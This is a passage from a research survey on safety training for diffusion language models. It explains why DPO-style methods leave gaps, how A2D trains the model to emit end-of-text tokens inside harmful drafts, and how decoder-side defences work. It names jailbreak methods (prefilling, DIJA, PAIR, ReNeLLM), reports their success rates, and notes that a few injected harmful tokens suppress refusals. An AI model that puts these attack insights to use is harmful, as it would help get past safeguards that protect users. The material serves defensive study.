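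| Nothing | Harmful answer | Less likely |
| Part of a harmful answer | Rest of that answer | Less likely |
| Part of a harmful answer | Refusal | No direct training |

When training lowers the probability of one word, the probability of others must rise, and most of the increase goes to words that were already likely. Suppose that at one masked position in a harmful draft, the model gives the original word a probability of 0.6, a synonym 0.3 and the start of a refusal 0.1. If a gradient step acts directly on the scores that produce these probabilities and lowers the original word to 0.29, the synonym rises to 0.58 and the refusal only to 0.13. The loss improves, but the model will probably still continue the harmful answer. Repeated updates on varied harmful answers would eventually lower the synonym too, and shared weights may help raise the probability of the refusal, but the model would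 still have to learn the safe continuation without an example of one.

The measured results fit this partial coverage. VRPO greatly weakened prefilling attacks on LLaDA but did much less against DIJA. Its success against prefilling means that a fully masked start can't be the whole explanation for weak safety training. In the tests by Yamabe and Sakuma, DPO likewise did more against PAD than against DIJA. Their data may have weakened DPO's effect, because they chose the preferred response by a label that covers usefulness as well as safety, so in some pairs it could have been the less safe one.

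Yamabe and Sakuma say that a DPO version of Recovery Alignment should be feasible. Each pair would need a safe completion written for a particular harmful draft, and producing these completions would take substantial resources. The two completions could share the same visible words, with the ELBO covering only the masked positions. This would fill in the missing last row of the table, but the noise and the bound gap would remain.

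### A2D: end tokens in place of a sequence likelihood

A2D fills the gap by giving every masked position in a harmful answer the same target, the end-of-text token. If h₁ to h₆ are the words of a harmful answer, one training example might be:

| | Response |
|---|---|
| Input | h₁ □ h₃ □ □ h₆ |
| Target | h₁ [end] h₃ [end] [end] h₆ |

The loss is the ordinary masked-diffusion loss with the targets changed:

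$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,M}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M}\log \pi_\theta(\text{[end]} \mid x, y_{\setminus M})\Big]$$

For safe responses, including safe answers to harmful prompts, the targets are the original words. A2D needs no reference model and no estimate of how likely a response is. Random masks still make the gradient noisy, but the loss doesn't pass a noisy total through a sigmoid or exponential, so the noise doesn't bias the loss as it does in DPO and GRPO. Because the masking level varies, A2D trains the model to stop at every stage of a harmful draft.

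Jeung and colleagues report these attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent:

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 12.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 16.7 | 22.1 | 9.4 |
| Prefilling | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| DIJA | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Average for the VRPO baseline | 21.6 | 48.6 | 22.7 |

Attacks that supply part of the response almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from disguised requests. DIJA's success rate stayed below 4% under five decoding rules. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA varied more, from 8.8% with right-to-left decoding to 22.5% with left-to-right.

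Capability changed little. The largest drop was 2.1 points, in LLaDA 1.5's mathematics score, and the LLaDA models improved on code. When Jeung and colleagues used a common word, a rare word or an unused symbol as the refusal signal, MMLU scores were 2.7 to 7.9 points lower than with the end token. The models had already learned to use the end token as padding, which may be why it did less damage.

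A2D refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest. On the 70 long OR-Bench prompts, the share answered after A2D fell from 55.7% to 47.1% for LLaDA and from 14.3% to 12.9% for Dream, but rose from 45.7% to 54.3% for LLaDA 1.5.

The end token can also serve as a warning signal. If the model gives it a high probability at the first position before writing anything, the developer can stop generation immediately. With a threshold of 0.9, this made refusals about six times faster on AdvBench and led the model to refuse 1.6% of XSTest prompts.

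No published test compares A2D directly with Recovery Alignment. In separate studies using JailbreakBench requests, DIJA's success rate against LLaDA fell from 87.5% to 1.3% after A2D and from 92.0% to 35.7% after Recovery Alignment. A2D's task is easier because filling the gaps with end tokens is enough to make an attack fail, while Recovery Alignment requires a readable response that fits around the attacker's words. But for a user with a borderline question, an answer that breaks off without explanation is less useful than a refusal that offers an alternative.

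### Changing the decoder instead of the model

Other defences don't change the model's weights. The decoding method in *Beyond Token Positions* detects refusal tokens that persist through the early steps and makes the decoder keep them. It reduced attack success on LLaDA and Dream with little loss of usefulness. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also aims to reduce harmful output without changing the weights.

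Such methods do not estimate likelihoods, but one that relies on early refusal tokens works only if the model produces them. After an attacker put four tokens of a harmful answer into the draft, LLaDA's probability of giving a stock refusal was close to zero, so the decoder would have few refusal tokens to keep.
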